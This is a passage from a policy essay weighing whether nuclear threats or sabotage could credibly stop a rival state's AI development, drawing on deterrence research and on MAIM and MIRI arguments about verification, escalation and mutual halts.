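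Timing is also a problem. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear weapons, the country would have to make its threat before that happened, yet its case for acting would be clearest just as its arsenal was about to become useless. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a government in this position might feel it had to strike first. The target could find that danger very believable and respond by speeding up its AI development.

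### The nuclear balance

In 2026 American companies make the strongest public AI systems, so a nuclear threat meant to stop the leader would most likely come from China or Russia. China has a much smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States, whereas the threatener had the larger arsenal in all three plausible successes on Downes and Glaser's list. Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so Washington might assume a new one was a bluff.

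Russia has about as many warheads as the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja think that countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging rivals or stealing their best systems. Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it cannot otherwise compete. But Western officials facing a Russian threat over AI would remember years of nuclear warnings over Ukraine that Russia did not carry out.

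If China took the lead in AI, the United States could back a threat with a larger nuclear arsenal, but Glaser would expect China's ability to destroy American cities in retaliation to matter more. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear powers did no better than other states at getting their way, even against small countries without nuclear weapons, which would seem to be the easiest targets.

This record is weak evidence about nuclear threats against AI development, because it comes from a handful of crises and researchers still disagree about whether warhead numbers decided any of them.

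### Cyberattack and other alternatives

A nuclear threat is harder to believe when the state making it has a milder way to get what it wants. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state trying to stop a rival's AI development has several, because security at most laboratories is lax, the largest data centers are hard to hide underground, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. A state that could do serious damage with a cyberattack would have trouble convincing anyone that it would start a nuclear war instead.

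MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined country. Developers save copies of their work and can restart a damaged training run. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

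If those critics are right, a government might turn to a nuclear threat because everything else had failed. This would meet another of Sechser and Fuhrmann's conditions, that conventional forces are not enough. MIRI makes the related point that damaging a country's AI project may not be enough punishment to deter it if it sees world dominance as the prize, so the threatener would have to endanger other things the country values.

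Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, explain why a country might not obey a threat of sabotage alone. It loses its program whether it halts the program or has it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow the country down, make it spend heavily on defenses, and push it toward less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a way to buy time, but in making it they concede that the target might not comply.

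A nuclear threat would add a penalty for refusing, but the target can make nuclear threats too. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American 2018 Nuclear Posture Review as a sign that Washington might answer a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to weigh that before attacking an American data center. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that vague threats can work, since nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack. But in their example a country is protecting its own infrastructure. At most, it suggests that nuclear weapons would help the owner of a data center more than a rival that wanted to destroy it.

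Conventional attacks on AI facilities could also lead to nuclear war. According to Delaney, if China used its long-range missiles for a conventional strike on the United States, Americans seemingly wouldn't recognize it as non-nuclear. Such a strike could start a nuclear war by mistake, and both governments would know this.

Nuclear fear would most plausibly slow AI development if a nuclear warning came during a series of attacks on data centers. In all three cases where a nuclear threat plausibly worked, the target was already fighting the threatener or expected to be soon. A warning during the attacks would resemble those cases much more than a peacetime ultimatum would. Three cases aren't many, but the pattern fits what Schelling expected.

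### Whether anyone could see the line

Kennedy knew what he was asking the Soviet Union to remove, and American aircraft could photograph the missiles. A rival's satellites can find a large data center but can't show what is running inside it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. Checking compliance would mean inspecting a country's economic and military secrets.

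The public products of AI companies are a poor guide too, because leading laboratories have stronger models than they release. A government that judged its rival by these products might not notice that a laboratory had crossed the line until well afterward. Spies could shorten that delay, but MIRI notes that even developers can't reliably predict how good their next system will be at a given task, and that they can improve a system a good deal after its main training ends.

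In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that a threat of sabotage can keep AI development stable only if countries can see much of each other's projects and can do them real damage. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival governments watch. That balance would be hard to maintain, especially since companies have their own reasons to protect their secrets.

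Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage would give governments leverage to demand inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI until the rival let inspectors in. The demand would then be clear, but it would be blackmail of a kind governments usually resist.

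Hendrycks and Khoja answer more generally that a deterrent line needn't be precise. They argue that vague laws still influence people, and that a government can use talks or early, limited attacks to explain what it won't accept. Their argument holds when the penalties are mild. NATO was also deliberately vague about when it would use nuclear weapons first, but Soviet leaders could hardly have invaded West Germany without realizing they were doing so. A laboratory, however, might cross a line in AI research without its own government knowing.

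Because AI development is hard to observe, a nuclear threat against it would be difficult to believe or obey. A government that had stopped development would have no good way to prove it, so it might expect punishment even if it complied. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how a country might fire missiles at a data center because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous system there. Unclear threats also have a poor record, since the American signals over Vietnam in 1969 and Egypt in 1973 had little or no visible effect.

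MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, because outsiders could monitor those more easily. But the rival would have to give up far more, and long before anyone could show that its work was dangerous. It could therefore find this demand harder to accept, even though the demand is clearer.

### Progress in small steps

Western governments wore down Russia's warnings by increasing aid to Ukraine a little at a time. AI advances in small steps even when nobody is trying to erode a threat. Each new model is somewhat better than the last, and each new data center somewhat larger. It is hard to imagine a government starting a nuclear war over any one of them. If a government that had threatened to do so tolerated several, its rival would have good reason to doubt that it would act on the next.

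Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps," with faster progress in some fields than in others. If he is right, a rival would have no obvious moment to attack. No single step would give one country total control either, which weakens the argument that the rival's survival was at stake. A sudden leap would create a clearer line but leave less time to enforce it. MIRI notes that some people think a recursion could move too fast for a rival to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that it would take months to years.

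The threatener can use small steps as well. Delaney argues that China could begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, and that escalating gradually would show it was serious. The Soviet Union's second threat to China in 1969 worked after a similar escalation. But that escalation included a deadly ambush, so the case gives little reason to think that a government could show its resolve through minor steps alone.

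Ukraine is only an analogy for AI development, and the two cases differ in one important way. The Biden administration decided whether to send Ukraine each new weapon and could pause to see how Russia reacted. Delaney notes that private companies make many of the main decisions about AI in the United States. They would not necessarily slow down to see how a foreign government reacted, and Washington would have to control them before it could comply with any threat.

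### What the target gets for complying

A country that gave up its most advanced AI work would want assurance that the threatener wouldn't use the delay to pull ahead. It would also fear further demands. Both worries would be worse than they were with the missiles in Cuba, because the AI program the country gave up might have been its best protection against the next demand.

The obvious remedy is for both sides to stop. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own. In the example where both sides fear subjection, suppose a mutual halt with good inspections cut the target's stake from 60 to 15, so that it would accept only a 15 percent risk of war to keep its program. Suppose the threatener also lost 10 units by giving up its own program. Getting its way would then be worth less, so its stake would fall to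 50 and its harm from war to 90, but it would still accept a risk of up to about 56 percent. Despite the loss, offering to stop would restore most of the threatener's advantage.

The record supports fairly well the idea that such offers matter. Khrushchev got concessions for removing his missiles, and of the targets in the three plausible successes, only Japan gave up something vital.

A promise about superintelligence would be much harder to trust. Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that any earlier promise could bind the country once it was far stronger than everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules, and switches that would let countries jointly shut down AI projects. If these worked, each government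 could see that the other had stopped, and neither would need a nuclear threat to enforce most of the agreement.

Mazarr would instead start with reassurance. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs, while making their own societies more resilient to AI-related dangers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience and does not try to limit the pace of AI progress. These plans would make an attack less tempting, but they would not satisfy a government that wanted AI development to stop.

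A nuclear threat might still push a rival into negotiations it had refused. China agreed to border talks in 1969 while it feared an attack on its nuclear sites, but it did not give up its nuclear program. It had started that program partly because of American nuclear threats in 1955. A country threatened over its AI could likewise agree to talk while working harder, and more secretly, on AI.
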